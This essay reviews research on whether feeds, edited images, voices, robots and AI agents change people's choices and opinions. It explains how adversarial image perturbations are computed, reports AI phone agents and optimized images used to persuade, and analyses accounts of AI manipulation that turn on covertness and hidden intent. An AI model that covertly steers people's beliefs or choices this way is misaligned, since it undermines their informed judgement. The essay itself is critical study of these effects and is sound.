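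The two extension experiments offer a weak test of the theory that small effects build up. Piccardi's participants spent an average of 44 minutes a day on their X feeds, or about five hours over the week of treatment. Stray's participants spent far less time each day, but about 13 hours in total over the three months or more before the final survey. If effects simply accumulated with exposure, the effect should have been larger in Stray's experiment, but it was smaller. Stray's treatments were also milder, so this is far from decisive. The result fits the possibility that feelings towards the other party depend more on what people have seen in the past few days than on everything they have seen since they joined.

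## Can images and video change minds without an argument?

The reranking experiments changed which posts people read, and many of those posts made arguments in words. A picture can influence people without words. If a hotel retouches a photograph of one of its rooms, a viewer may see the room as larger or brighter, choose that hotel over another, or come to believe that the hotel is a good one. As with feeds, evidence for one of these effects isn't evidence for the others.

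### Pictures altered to fool a computer

Much of the recent evidence on perception comes from research on a weakness in image classifiers, which are programs that label what a picture shows. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a picture, calculated to make a classifier mislabel it. Suppose the picture shows a vase and the attacker wants the label "cat". For each number that makes up the picture, software works out whether raising or lowering it slightly would make the classifier more confident that it sees a cat. It nudges all the numbers accordingly, then repeats the process, solving

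$$\min_{x'} \; -\log P(\text{cat} \mid x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } i$$

Here $x$ is the original picture, $x'$ is the altered one, and ε is the most that any number in the picture may change, on a scale from 0 to 255. Small changes are enough because there are so many of them. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If each change raised the classifier's score for "cat" by only 0.0001, together they would raise it by about 15.

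Nobody can calculate how each pixel affects a human brain, so in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered pictures to fool ten classifiers at once, hoping the same changes would also fool people. They gave each classifier a first layer that blurs pictures roughly as the eye does. Then 38 people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashing patterns that cut the viewing short, and chose between two labels, such as cat and dog. In these trials, the alterations changed pixel values by up to 32 levels, an eighth of the full range, which is enough to notice.

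People made more mistakes with these pictures than with control pictures that had the same pattern added upside down. To check that the changes did more than spoil the picture, the researchers ran trials in which neither label was right and the changes were slightly larger, up to 40 levels. For example, they altered a picture of an aeroplane towards "dog" and offered only "cat" and "dog" as labels. More than half the time, people chose the label that the classifiers would have chosen, and this held for all three pairs of categories.

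*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with the same design and number of participants, in which errors were 4 to 9 percentage points higher than with the upside-down control. Some of this rise may be because the changes hid useful parts of the picture. When people had unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, they still made more errors with the altered pictures (13.5% against 8.9%).

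Their main experiments had no time limit and used changes of only 2 to 16 levels. In one, 389 people saw two copies of the same picture, such as an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". They had to pick the more cat-like copy in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like copy in others. Averaged over all sizes of change, they picked the copy altered towards the requested category 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. With changes of two levels, they did so 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a classifier that had not been used to make the pictures. A researcher would need about 4,900 choices to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 52% from chance.

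People made few errors when asked what a single altered picture showed, even at 16 levels of alteration. For example, they still recognized an omelette as an omelette. Participants typically felt that they were choosing arbitrarily (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024, *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*).

Some image classifiers are harder to fool because they were trained on altered pictures with the correct labels. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used these "robust" classifiers to alter pictures of animals. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose from nine kinds of animal. With the largest changes, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original animal, and 60% matched the one the researchers had picked in advance, compared with 11% by chance. Changes of the same overall size designed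 with an ordinary classifier had almost no effect.

These changes are not tiny, though. The limit applied to the whole picture, and if the changes were spread evenly, each number could move by about 20 levels. Software can also concentrate the changes where they matter, so the altered pictures can contain recognizable features of the new animal. If enough features of a bird are added to a photograph of a dog, it isn't very surprising that people start to report a bird.

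Robust classifiers also don't categorize images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 pictures on which two robust classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier's label matched a person's choice 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the pictures made using that classifier, no better than guessing. The majority choice of the other participants matched the person's choice at least 85% of the time. Seventeen other classifiers, not used to make the pictures, agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average.

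**How far people and classifiers agree.** Researchers earlier disagreed about how people see pictures that look like abstract patterns but that a classifier labels with great confidence. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) reported that around 90% of participants agreed with the classifier more often than chance. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) reanalysed the data and found that the average participant, choosing from 48 labels, agreed with the classifier on only about 10% of the pictures, compared with 2% for guessing. Under the original way of counting, 45% of participants would have counted as agreeing with the classifier even if they had been blindfolded.

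Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were guessing from colours and shapes. One picture, which the classifier called a volcano, contained a bright orange curve. When the alternative labels also fitted a picture's features, as lighter, missile and table lamp fitted the curve, people chose the classifier's label 28.5% of the time across ten pictures, barely above the 25% expected by chance. With pictures resembling television static, they did no better than chance.

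This criticism seriously weakens the claim that people generally read such patterns as classifiers do. Dujmović and colleagues accept the result of the experiment by Elsayed and colleagues, but point out that people's accuracy fell by less than 10%. Their criticism predates the paired-picture experiment by Veerabadran and colleagues, whose design partly addresses the worry about guessing, because people chose differently between the same two pictures depending on the question.

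None of these experiments tested whether altered images change what people like, want or believe, so a 52% bias about cats doesn't show that such images can persuade. Evidence of persuasion would have to show, for example, that similar changes can make a politician look more trustworthy and that voters who see the altered photograph then think better of the politician.

### Images too brief to notice

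A subliminal image is one that people can't consciously see, usually because it appears too briefly. The altered pictures above weren't subliminal. Even when a picture was shown for 63 milliseconds, people could usually tell what it showed, and in the later experiments they could look for as long as they liked. Elsayed and Mozer do connect the two, arguing that people often use signals too weak for them to be aware of.

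The fear of subliminal advertising goes back to 1957, when the market researcher James Vicary said that flashing "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" during films had raised sales at a cinema. He later admitted that he had too little data to draw any conclusion. Better experiments have found effects under narrow conditions. In 2006 Johan Karremans, Wolfgang Stroebe and Jasper Claus reported that flashing the name of a brand of iced tea made people more likely to choose it, but only if they were already thirsty.

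Charles Trappey's 1996 meta-analysis, which pooled experiments on subliminal advertising and consumer choice, put the average correlation at about 0.06. If half of all people choose the product, this is like 53% choosing it after a hidden advert and 47% without one. A 2016 meta-analysis by Evan Weingarten and colleagues found a larger average effect of words on behaviour, around a third of an SD, but it included words that people could see as well as hidden ones. Both say more about small immediate choices than about opinions, and neither gives much reason to think that a hidden picture could change someone's politics. (The European Union's AI Act restricts subliminal techniques all the same.)

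### Editing a picture until it wins

Advertisers have little need to hide anything if they can make a better picture. Cherep and colleagues (2026) automated this in *Visual Persuasion*, mainly to study what sways vision-language models, AI systems that take in both pictures and text and increasingly shop or search for people. They also showed the resulting pictures to people.

The study used 100 pictures for each of four tasks: choosing a product, a house, a hotel and a job candidate. An image-editing model first made each picture more appealing, following a simple instruction to keep its subject the same. To optimize the pictures further, a vision-language model compared two versions, in both orders so that position couldn't decide the result, and generated an explanation for its choice. Another model used the explanation to write new editing instructions, which the editor applied. This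 process ran for 10 to 30 rounds.

The researchers tried three variants. VisualTextGrad uses a critic's comments to guide each revision. VisualFeedbackDescent keeps a new version only if the judge prefers it to the current best. In CVPO, the researchers' own method, a panel of three judges compares two versions, and the losing version is rewritten.

In the first human experiment, 64 people each made 30 choices between versions of the pictures. The table shows how often people chose each version, where 50% means they had no preference.

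| Method | Original | After one edit | After repeated edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualTextGrad | 30.1% | 62.2% | 61.5% |
| VisualFeedbackDescent | 29.9% | 55.6% | 68.4% |
| CVPO | 28.9% | 58.8% | 66.3% |

People clearly preferred edited pictures to originals, but most of the gain came from the first edit. Repeated editing significantly improved on the first edit only with VisualFeedbackDescent. The improvement with CVPO just missed significance (p = 0.057), and there was none with VisualTextGrad.

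A second experiment, with 50 people, compared the three methods' final pictures directly. CVPO's won 52% of the time, VisualTextGrad's 51% and VisualFeedbackDescent's 48%, with no significant differences. The AI models' preferences were much stronger. GPT-5 Mini, for example, chose CVPO's pictures 77% of the time and VisualTextGrad's 19%. Cherep and colleagues warn that their human experiments were too small to detect slight differences, but a gap as large as GPT-5 Mini's would have been obvious. Much of the optimization seems to have fitted the pictures to the preferences of AI judges.

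It's also doubtful that these pictures worked "without an argument". The edits added pools and fire pits to houses, added marble tables and chandeliers to hotels, and removed power lines. A person who prefers a house with a pool is responding sensibly to what the picture shows, but the pool doesn't exist. Cherep and colleagues concede that presentation and substance can be hard to separate, and that some edits add features a buyer could rationally want. Changes of lighting or framing are better examples of influence without information, but the experiment didn't measure their effect on people separately.

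The team tested one defence, in which a model evened out irrelevant differences between two pictures before people chose between them. After three passes, people's preference for the optimized pictures shrank, partly because the process also improved the originals.

*LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) reports a similar preference in advertising. Participants chose AI-generated adverts over human-made ones 59.1% of the time. The words and pictures varied together, so the preference can't be attributed to the images alone, although 32% of the written comments praised the colours or the way image and text fitted together. Among people who recognized the AI advert, the figure dropped to 50.3%, effectively a tie with the 49.7% who chose the human-made one. The paper concludes that quality outweighs any prejudice against AI, but it compares the 50.3% with the 40.9% that human-made adverts won overall, not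 with their share in this group.

Image generators can also pick up biases from people's choices. Developers often train them with a reward model, a program that learns from ratings to predict which images people will prefer. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found that people tend to rate images with more attractive faces higher, even when the image quality is the same or lower. Reward models learn this bias, and generators trained on them produce images that reflect it. This can happen without anyone intending it, just as a platform can end up promoting quarrels.

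### Matching the picture to the viewer

A system that knows its audience could give each person a different picture. To help develop such systems, Kim, Han and colleagues (2025), in *PVP*, built a dataset of 28,454 images meant to support 596 messages, such as "Do not smoke". The images came from an image generator or a web search, and each used one of nine strategies, such as showing a good consequence or an unpleasant emotion. The researchers had 2,521 people in South Korea rate images from 0 to 10 on how strongly each one motivated them to adopt the behaviour. The raters also filled in questionnaires about personality and values.

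Psychological information about the viewer improved the predictions very little. A model that predicted ratings from the message and the image alone reached a correlation of 0.23 with people's scores. Adding the viewer's values raised this to 0.25. Squaring these correlations shows that the models account for about 5% and 6% of the variation in scores.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on self-reported ratings and did not track behaviour. People who already practised a behaviour, and so didn't need persuading, gave its images an average rating of 5.0, compared with 4.3 from those who didn't practise it. Ratings also varied widely by message, averaging 8.19 for "Reduce your speed when there are many pedestrians" and 1.70 for "Do squats". So the ratings partly measure whether people agree with the message or find it easy to follow.

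The team also trained a model to describe a persuasive picture for a given viewer. It scored 4.77 on average, against 4.59 and 4.45 for two general-purpose models. But no viewer saw the pictures, and the scores came from the prediction model, whose correlation with human ratings was only 0.25.

Park and Kim (2025), in *Do Vision-Language Models Understand Visual Persuasiveness?*, used 562 images from this dataset that all four raters had judged persuasive or all four had judged unpersuasive. They tested 220 combinations of a viewer trait and a visual feature, such as colour or composition, to see whether the feature worked better on some viewers than on others. Only one combination remained significant after correction for the number of tests. However, choosing images on which everyone agrees excludes the cases where personality would matter most, which weakens the result as evidence against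 personalization.

Park and Kim also found that vision-language models label far too many images as persuasive, often because the images contain a relevant object. A company that used such a model to judge its adverts would approve many that don't persuade people.

### A candidate with the voter's own face

The best-known attempt to change political judgements through a picture alone used personalized pictures. In *Facial similarity between voters and candidates causes influence*, Bailenson, Iyengar and colleagues (2008) used morphing software to blend voters' faces into photographs of candidates. Across three studies with more than 1,000 American voters, this resemblance partly influenced how people evaluated the candidates, who included George W. Bush and John Kerry, both already well known. According to a Stanford news report, nobody who was swayed by a blended photograph could tell it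 was a blend.

The same report says that the effect appeared among voters who didn't know the candidates well or weren't firmly attached to their positions or party. A standard formula for choices, which Cherep and colleagues also use, shows why this is likely:

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(U_A - U_B)}}$$

$U_A$ and $U_B$ are the overall appeal of candidates A and B to a particular voter. Suppose blending in the voter's face adds 0.2 to A's appeal. For a voter who is exactly undecided, the chance of choosing A rises from 50% to 55%. For a committed supporter of B, it rises only from 5% to 6%.

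Good Authority's *Do voters choose candidates who look like them* concludes from the studies that there are important limits on how much a candidate's appearance can affect an election. Outside politics, *Does Facial Resemblance Enhance Cooperation?* describes the evidence that people trust and help those who resemble them as mixed. The most reliable results come from experiments in which people must choose between versions of a face that differ only in how much they resemble the participant.

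Forced choices between near-identical pictures are good at revealing small effects because little else can influence the answer. Veerabadran and colleagues used the same design. Outside the laboratory, a voter also sees a party label, hears what the candidates say and talks to other people, and any of these can easily outweigh a slight resemblance.

### The same message as video and as text

Much of the worry about deepfakes, which are videos falsified with software, comes from the common assumption that video is especially convincing. *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) tested this assumption in two experiments with more than 7,000 Americans. Some participants watched a political video, some read a transcript of it, and a control group did neither.

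Wittenberg and colleagues distinguish between believing that an event happened and changing one's attitude because of it. Someone may accept that a senator made a speech without changing their attitude. People were clearly more likely to believe that an event had happened when they watched a video of it than when they read a transcript, but video's advantage in changing attitudes was much smaller. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that video is "not much more persuasive than reading text".

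This comparison can't isolate the effect of the pictures, because a video also adds a speaker's voice. But if video as a whole adds little to a transcript, the pictures probably don't add much on average either. The result also isn't evidence that the message itself is weak, since both groups received it.

Experiments with deepfakes support the same conclusion. People who watched a deepfake of a politician were no more likely to report false memories than people who read the same false story as text. A deepfake of a Dutch politician was no more persuasive than its words alone, and people found it much less credible than the real video it was based on. Those results depend on the quality of the fake, and software has improved since, so a modern deepfake might be as credible as a real video. Even then, the experiments with real videos suggest that the added credibility would mostly make people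 more likely to believe the event happened. That belief could be damaging enough if the video showed someone taking a bribe they never took.

In health communication, text may even be more persuasive than video. *Examining the Persuasive Effects of Health Communication in Short Videos*, a systematic review, cites earlier findings that stories have smaller effects as video than as text. One proposed reason is that readers have to imagine the events themselves, while viewers can take them in with little effort.

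All these experiments asked people to pay attention to what they were given to watch or read, which a feed doesn't do. In later work, described in MIT's *Analyzing pathways to persuasion*, Wittenberg examined whether video's main advantage is that it captures and holds attention. If so, how many more people stop scrolling for a video could matter much more than a small difference in how far it persuades each of them. Suppose a transcript moves each reader by 1 point and the video moves each viewer by 1.1 points. If 10 users in 100 read the transcript and 40 in 100 watch the video, the total shift per 100 users is 10 points for the transcript and 44 for the video, almost entirely because more people watched. A feed ranked by viewing time would widen the gap by showing the video to more people.

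## Can a voice, a gesture or a physical presence change minds?

A video adds both a face and a voice to a transcript, so researchers can't tell how much each contributes to video's small persuasive advantage over text. To measure the effect of a voice or a gesture, they have to keep the words fixed and change only the delivery.

Recordings of real speeches rarely allow this comparison, because speakers change their delivery along with their subject. Damann, Knox and Lucas (2024), in *A Framework for Studying Causal Effects of Speech Style*, found that in the 2012 US presidential campaign Barack Obama varied his pitch and volume more when he turned to religion or the economy. If listeners warmed to those passages, either the words or the voice could be the reason. The framework describes an utterance by its transcript *t*, its sound *a* and its silent video *v*. If *Y* is a listener's judgement,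 the effect of a different delivery *a′* is

$$Y(t, a', v) - Y(t, a, v)$$

Researchers can edit a recording with software or hire an actor to say the words again. Software can isolate one feature, for example by shifting the pitch without changing the pace, but real speakers seldom change only one feature. An actor sounds natural but changes pace, stress and loudness together. Damann and colleagues used both methods to make nearly 1,000 recordings. Their results suggest that average pitch, the feature researchers study most, doesn't necessarily have the largest effect on listeners.

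### Lower voices in mock elections

For *Sounds like a winner* (2012), the political scientist Casey Klofstad and colleagues recorded men and women saying "I urge you to vote for me this November". They used software to make a higher-pitched and a lower-pitched version of each recording, and listeners voted for one of the two. Male and female listeners both chose the lower-pitched version, whether the speaker was a man or a woman.

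The early experiments on pitch and leadership used undergraduates. *Perceptions of Competence, Strength, and Age Influence Voters to Select Leaders* (Klofstad, Anderson and Nowicki, 2015) used 803 American adults aged 18 to 78. They voted between a higher and a lower version of each voice, which differed in pitch by about as much as middle C and the A below it. The lower version won about 60% of the votes when the speaker was a man. When the speaker was a woman, it won 67% of men's votes and 76% of women's.

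These listeners knew nothing else about the candidates. In *Persistence of voice pitch bias against policy differences*, Cinar and Kıbrıs (2023) also gave 185 Turkish students a policy to consider. The students chose between a lower and a higher recording of the same speaker, each promising to spend a certain amount per person on health or education. Nearly all the students wanted more spending on both. When the two promises were equal, the lower voice won 64.5% of the votes. The researchers then reduced the lower voice's promise in steps, while the higher voice always promised 10,000 lira. A promise 2% smaller was enough to cancel the lower voice's advantage among male candidates, but among female candidates it had to be 10% smaller.

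The result for men suggests that pitch matters little when voters have any other information. The result for women is harder to explain. Lower-voiced women who offered 10% less still got about half the votes, although students who cared only about policy would almost never have chosen them. Pitch may have outweighed the money for many students, or some may have stopped listening closely to the amounts, since each student judged 18 pairs. The researchers did not register their plan in advance, and a replication with older voters would help.

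The preference for lower voices also has exceptions. Anderson and Klofstad (2012), in *Preference for Leaders with Masculine Voices*, held mock elections for two posts that women usually hold, and found that female voters had no preference between higher and lower male voices. In the real 2012 elections to the US House of Representatives, candidates with lower voices did better against men, but those with higher voices did better against women. Comparisons of real politicians can't hold constant what the candidates say, or much else about them.

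A mock vote also measures support for the speaker, not agreement with what the speaker says. A listener may vote for a deep-voiced candidate for mayor and still disagree with her views on parking.

### An authoritative shopping assistant

In *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a synthetic voice could steer people's choices. They used commercial software to produce female Mandarin voices in five styles: authoritative, friendly, emotional, urgent and uncertain. The styles differed in pace, pitch, tone and pauses, and each had a normal and an exaggerated form. A neutral voice served as the baseline.

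The 36 participants, whose average age was 22.6, used a website that imitated voice shopping and question answering. In one task they chose between options, one of which the voice promoted. In the question-answering version, the promoted option was false. The table shows how often people chose the promoted option.

| Task and style | Neutral voice | Styled voice |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping, authoritative (normal) | 2.9% | 35.3% |
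| Shopping, authoritative (exaggerated) | 2.9% | 61.7% |
| Question answering, authoritative | 22.7% | 77.3% |
| Question answering, emotional | 27.2% | 81.8% |
| Question answering, friendly | 34.8% | 55.9% |

These would be enormous effects, but Zhang and colleagues also adjusted the text to suit each voice. They describe the changes as minimal, but even a few words can make a recommendation sound more certain. The results therefore show the combined effect of each voice and its script.

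The paper's reported increase of 2,028% for shopping is also misleading. The baseline rate of 2.9% matches one choice out of 34, and 61.7% is about 21 out of 34. If the baseline was one choice, a second would have cut the increase to about 950%. The experiment also can't show which feature of a voice mattered. The authoritative voice was meant to be low and the friendly one higher, but at normal strength the friendly recordings averaged 225 Hz and the authoritative ones 238 Hz.

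In other tasks, participants gave ratings on a seven-point scale. The effects there were much smaller and sometimes the opposite of what was intended. An emotional voice raised people's intention to buy from 3.12 to 3.76, but exaggerating it removed most of the gain. In question answering, an urgent voice lowered trust in the information from 4.78 to 3.85, and a friendly one lowered it from 4.91 to 4.42. One participant thought the friendly voice was too casual for the subject. So a style that helps sell a product may make a factual claim less believable.

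### When the AI can answer back

Holding the words constant is harder in a conversation, because the listener's replies affect what the AI says next. *The Sound of Persuasion* reports an experiment in which 4,300 people spoke by phone with AI agents that tried to change their views on a political topic. The researchers gave all the agents the same instructions but randomly assigned them a male-sounding or female-sounding voice.

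Female- and male-sounding voices were equally persuasive overall. Female-sounding voices did worse when they took positions that clashed with stereotypes about women's politics, while male-sounding voices had no such disadvantage. The agents' wording could vary from call to call, so the comparison is less controlled than in the pitch experiments, but this experiment measured political views, which most research on voices doesn't. If a deeper voice generally made an argument more convincing, the male-sounding agents should have had some advantage. With the sample split evenly, the researchers could reliably have detected a difference of about 0.09 standard deviations, so a smaller one may exist.

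To test cleanly whether an AI persuades better aloud than in writing, researchers could play a message to one group and give another group the same message in print. Live conversations make the comparison harder because people talk differently from how they type. In *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation* (2026), people who debated an AI aloud exchanged more messages, used many more words and covered a wider range of ideas than those who typed. The experiment did not measure their opinions. Even if the speakers' opinions had changed more, the extra talking could have been the reason rather than the sound of the AI's voice.

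### Robots that gesture and avatars that mimic

A robot can use gaze, gesture and distance as well as its voice. *Designing persuasive robots* (Chidambaram, Chiang and Mutlu, 2012) compared four versions of a humanlike robot that made suggestions. One used expressive vocal cues, one used bodily cues, one used both and one used neither. People followed the robot's suggestions more often when it used non-verbal cues, and bodily cues worked better than vocal ones.

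This is the right kind of comparison, but only 32 people took part. The bodily version also combined several behaviours, so the experiment can't show whether people responded to the robot's gaze, its gestures or how close it stood.

Later results are inconsistent. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which people complied more with a robot security guard if they saw it as more humanlike. Four other studies varied how human a robot seemed and found no significant effect on compliance. Results on authority are also mixed, and in one experiment people were more likely to comply with a robot that did not act as an authority. This seems to conflict with the result for the authoritative shopping voice, though a robot's orders may provoke resistance that a recommendation doesn't.

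Robots run by generative AI are even harder to study. *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* (2025) varied whether a robot wore clothes and whether it had knowledge about itself. People complied 9 times out of 12 with the robot that had both, and 6 out of 12 with the robot that had neither. Even if all 24 decisions were independent, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 40% of the time. A robot with self-knowledge can also say different things, so this comparison changes the robot's words as well as its appearance. One participant found the robot unpersuasive but followed all three of its suggestions, which is a good reason not to treat compliance as a change of mind.

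**Mimicry.** An avatar, or computer-drawn figure, can copy a person's movements more exactly than a human can. In 2005 Jeremy Bailenson and Nick Yee put about 70 students in virtual reality, where an avatar argued that students should have to carry identity cards on campus. For some students, the avatar repeated their own head movements four seconds later, and for the rest it replayed another participant's movements. Hardly any students noticed the mimicry, but those who were mimicked agreed more with the avatar, even though both groups heard the same words.

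This is unusually direct evidence that movement can affect agreement with a policy, but later experiments have given less support to the supposed mechanism. Joanna Hale and Antonia Hamilton (2016) had 50 people talk to avatars, and people felt more rapport with those that copied their head and body movements. When the researchers tried to repeat the result with 40 other people, following a plan registered in advance, mimicry had no detectable effect on rapport or trust. They didn't test persuasion, and 40 people are too few to exclude a modest effect. Still, if mimicry doesn't reliably make people like or trust an avatar, it is less clear why it should make them agree with one.

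### Trust, liking, attention and social habit

A speaker's delivery could persuade people because they trust the speaker more, like the speaker more or pay closer attention. The pitch experiments can partly separate trust from liking. In *Voice-based assessments of trustworthiness, competence, and warmth in blind and sighted adults*, lowering the pitch of men's voices made listeners rate them as more competent and trustworthy but had no detectable effect on ratings of warmth. Liking therefore probably doesn't explain the appeal of deep male voices.

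Perceived competence doesn't fit the votes well, though it looks like a better explanation. In the Turkish experiment by Cinar and Kıbrıs, a lower pitch raised competence ratings by 12.8 percentage points for women and only 6.2 for men. Yet men won 69% of the votes with the lower voice, while women won 60%. If impressions of competence produced the votes, women should have gained more. Klofstad and colleagues found that lower voices also sounded stronger and older, and that perceived age was the weakest influence on votes. But these are correlations between the same listeners' answers, and someone who already prefers a voice may call it competent for that reason.

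A robot that looks at people and gestures with its arms may persuade them simply because they pay more attention to what it says, and this explanation is difficult to rule out. Researchers could test it by asking participants afterwards what the robot said. If gestures increased compliance without improving memory, attention would be a weaker explanation.

A broader theory holds that people apply social habits to machines without thinking about it. Clifford Nass and his colleagues developed it in the 1990s, after finding that people rated a computer more favourably when the computer itself asked for the rating, as if to avoid hurting its feelings. Nass and Kwan Min Lee later reported that people preferred synthetic voices that seemed to have a personality like their own. However, *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions* (Hackney, Zangari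 and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2023 study found no such attraction when it matched a virtual human's vocal extroversion to the user's, and no improvement in the mental health exercise the virtual human was delivering.

The politeness result also failed to replicate when Evelien Heyselaar repeated the experiment with desktop computers in 2023. She suggested that people may treat a new kind of machine socially and stop once it becomes familiar. If so, experiments on people's first meeting with a robot or a talking assistant would overstate its influence on regular users.

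People don't treat robots entirely as people. In one experiment, participants protested more about a tedious task when a robot ran the session than when a human did. To test properly whether people respond to a machine's delivery because they treat it as a person, researchers would have to play everyone the same recording and tell half of them that it came from a machine. Most of the experiments here lack that comparison, so they can show only that people respond to the delivery.

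### From one choice to a lasting opinion

Most of these experiments measured a choice made within minutes, such as which voice to vote for, which product to choose on a website, or whether to accept a robot's suggestion. Such choices can change without any change of opinion. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of AI model and conversation style, all in typed chat. The combinations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most, and the two effects were uncorrelated. Providing information helped to change attitudes but not behaviour. Evidence that a voice increases sales may therefore be weak evidence that it could change someone's view of an issue such as immigration.

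Typed conversations also give some idea of how fast an effect might fade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a chat with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. The difference was 2.9 points on a 100-point scale, which implies that the chat's full effect was about 10 points. Between 36% and 42% of that effect remained a month later.

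If a well-chosen voice made such a conversation 10% more persuasive, it would add about 1 point immediately afterward. If that extra point faded at the same rate, about 0.4 would be left after a month. With a standard deviation of 25 points, a researcher would need more than 60,000 people in each group to detect that 0.4-point difference reliably, or fewer after adjusting for their earlier opinions. The Mandarin experiment had 36 participants and measured only immediate effects.

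## Is influence that nobody intended manipulation, and can it be banned?

A company that gives its shopping assistant an authoritative voice wants people to buy things. X's algorithmic feed moved some users' opinions to the right in 2023, perhaps only because its formula rewarded engagement. Most people would call a scheming salesman manipulative, but it is less clear whether the word applies to a formula. The distinction matters legally because the European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans some kinds of manipulation by AI systems.

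### Rival accounts of manipulation

In 2019 Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. The legal scholar Tegan Cohen adopts their definition in *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) and explains why it matters that the influence is hidden. People can notice open persuasion and think it over. Coercion takes away their choices but doesn't interfere with their judgement. Exploiting a weakness isn't enough to make influence manipulative. For example, an app for giving up smoking may use peer pressure, but its users know its purpose.

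Following the philosopher Radim Bělohrad, Cohen thinks manipulation requires a hidden intention to influence someone, though the content itself can be in plain view. A gruesome photograph on a cigarette packet is an open attempt to put smokers off. If a tobacco company pays influencers to hold cigarettes in their posts, everyone can see the cigarettes, but few people will realize why they are there.

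This account is hard to apply to a feed that nobody steered, because Susser and his co-authors describe manipulation as intentional and such a feed has no intention behind it to hide.

Michael Klenk, a philosopher at TU Delft, argues that manipulation doesn't require intention. In Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), he separates accidental influence from influence that serves a function. YouTube's recommender system optimizes for engagement, so it is no accident that it keeps people watching, even if no engineer had a particular viewer in mind. Rathenau Instituut's *Five conclusions about AI and manipulation* summarizes his view of manipulation as careless influence, in which the manipulator uses whatever works without caring whether it gives the other person good reasons.

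Careless influence can be open. Suppose an estate agent bakes bread before every viewing because the smell sells houses, and freely admits it. This still looks manipulative on Klenk's account, because the smell is no reason to buy the house, but not on Cohen's.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, set out four tests that a definition might combine:

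- **Incentive:** changing people's behaviour, beliefs or preferences would increase the system's reward in training.
- **Intent:** the system behaves as if it were planning how its influence will serve some objective. The researchers stress that this implies nothing about whether it has a mind, and doesn't excuse its designers.
- **Covertness:** the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
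- **Harm:** the person ends up worse off than they would have been otherwise.

They don't settle on a single definition, but they think covertness is probably necessary. In their view, people who know about the influence are being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. Those two categories don't seem to cover every case. Many people know that a feed is built to keep them scrolling, dislike this, and scroll anyway, though nobody is forcing them.

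*Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) describes their situation better. Étienne Brown, a philosopher at the University of Ottawa, uses Harry Frankfurt's distinction between what people want and what they want to want. At midnight, a man may want to watch another video but wish he wanted to go to bed. Brown argues that recommender systems frustrate these reflective wishes because they learn from behaviour, such as clicks, which is poor evidence of what people endorse. He presents this as an argument about authenticity, not a theory of manipulation, and he thinks recommendations can also help people understand themselves by making them question who they are.

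Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest asking users about such wishes. Facebook could ask users how much time they want to spend on it next month, and could ask people whose tastes have changed whether they approve of the change. The second question is less useful because a person whom a feed has drawn into extreme politics may approve wholeheartedly. Asking before the change as well would help.

### A feed, a picture and a voice

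The accounts lead to different conclusions when applied to three cases from the experiments: the X feed that promoted political activists, the pictures of houses, hotels and products that Cherep and colleagues optimized to be chosen, and the authoritative Mandarin voice that steered shoppers towards a promoted product.

| Account or test | Feed that promotes activists | Picture edited to win choices | Voice tuned to sell |
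|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser and co-authors) | No, unless somebody intended it | Only if the sales aim or a false detail is hidden | Only if it poses as a neutral adviser |
| Careless influence (Klenk) | Yes for time spent, doubtful for opinions | Yes | Yes |
| Incentive | To hold attention; to change opinions, unproven | To win the choice | To make the sale |
| Intent | None shown | Yes | Yes, on the company's part |
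| Covertness | Users know of the ranking, not of its effect | Viewers rarely know about the edits | Listeners hear the voice but don't know why it sounds that way |
| Harm | Politically disputed | Depends on the price and on false details | Depends on the purchase |
| Reflective wishes (Brown) | Depends on whether users endorse what they follow | Frustrated if the buyer later objects | Frustrated if it encourages impulse buying |

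The accounts of manipulation disagree most about the feed. A ranking formula built from predicted reactions has no term for whether a post gives the reader good reasons, so it is careless in Klenk's sense. But its function is to hold attention, and the change in opinions may have been a by-product. On his account, then, the way the feed keeps people scrolling is more clearly manipulative than its effect on their views on Ukraine. The change in opinions would itself have helped hold attention if the system had learned that conservative users stay longer and had promoted activists for that reason, but nobody has shown that X's system did this.

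Whether the picture and the voice count as manipulation depends largely on what has to be hidden from people. Shoppers know that a seller wants to sell, but they don't know that software rejected twenty duller versions of the photograph. Carroll, Chan and colleagues admit that it's unclear which kinds of ignorance should count. A person may not know how a system makes decisions, how its developers trained it, or even that it is there.

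A picture that shows a swimming pool the house doesn't have is easier to classify as manipulation than one that shows the house in flattering light. The false pool misleads the buyer about the house, and Carroll, Chan and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation.

### Testing for intent without a mind

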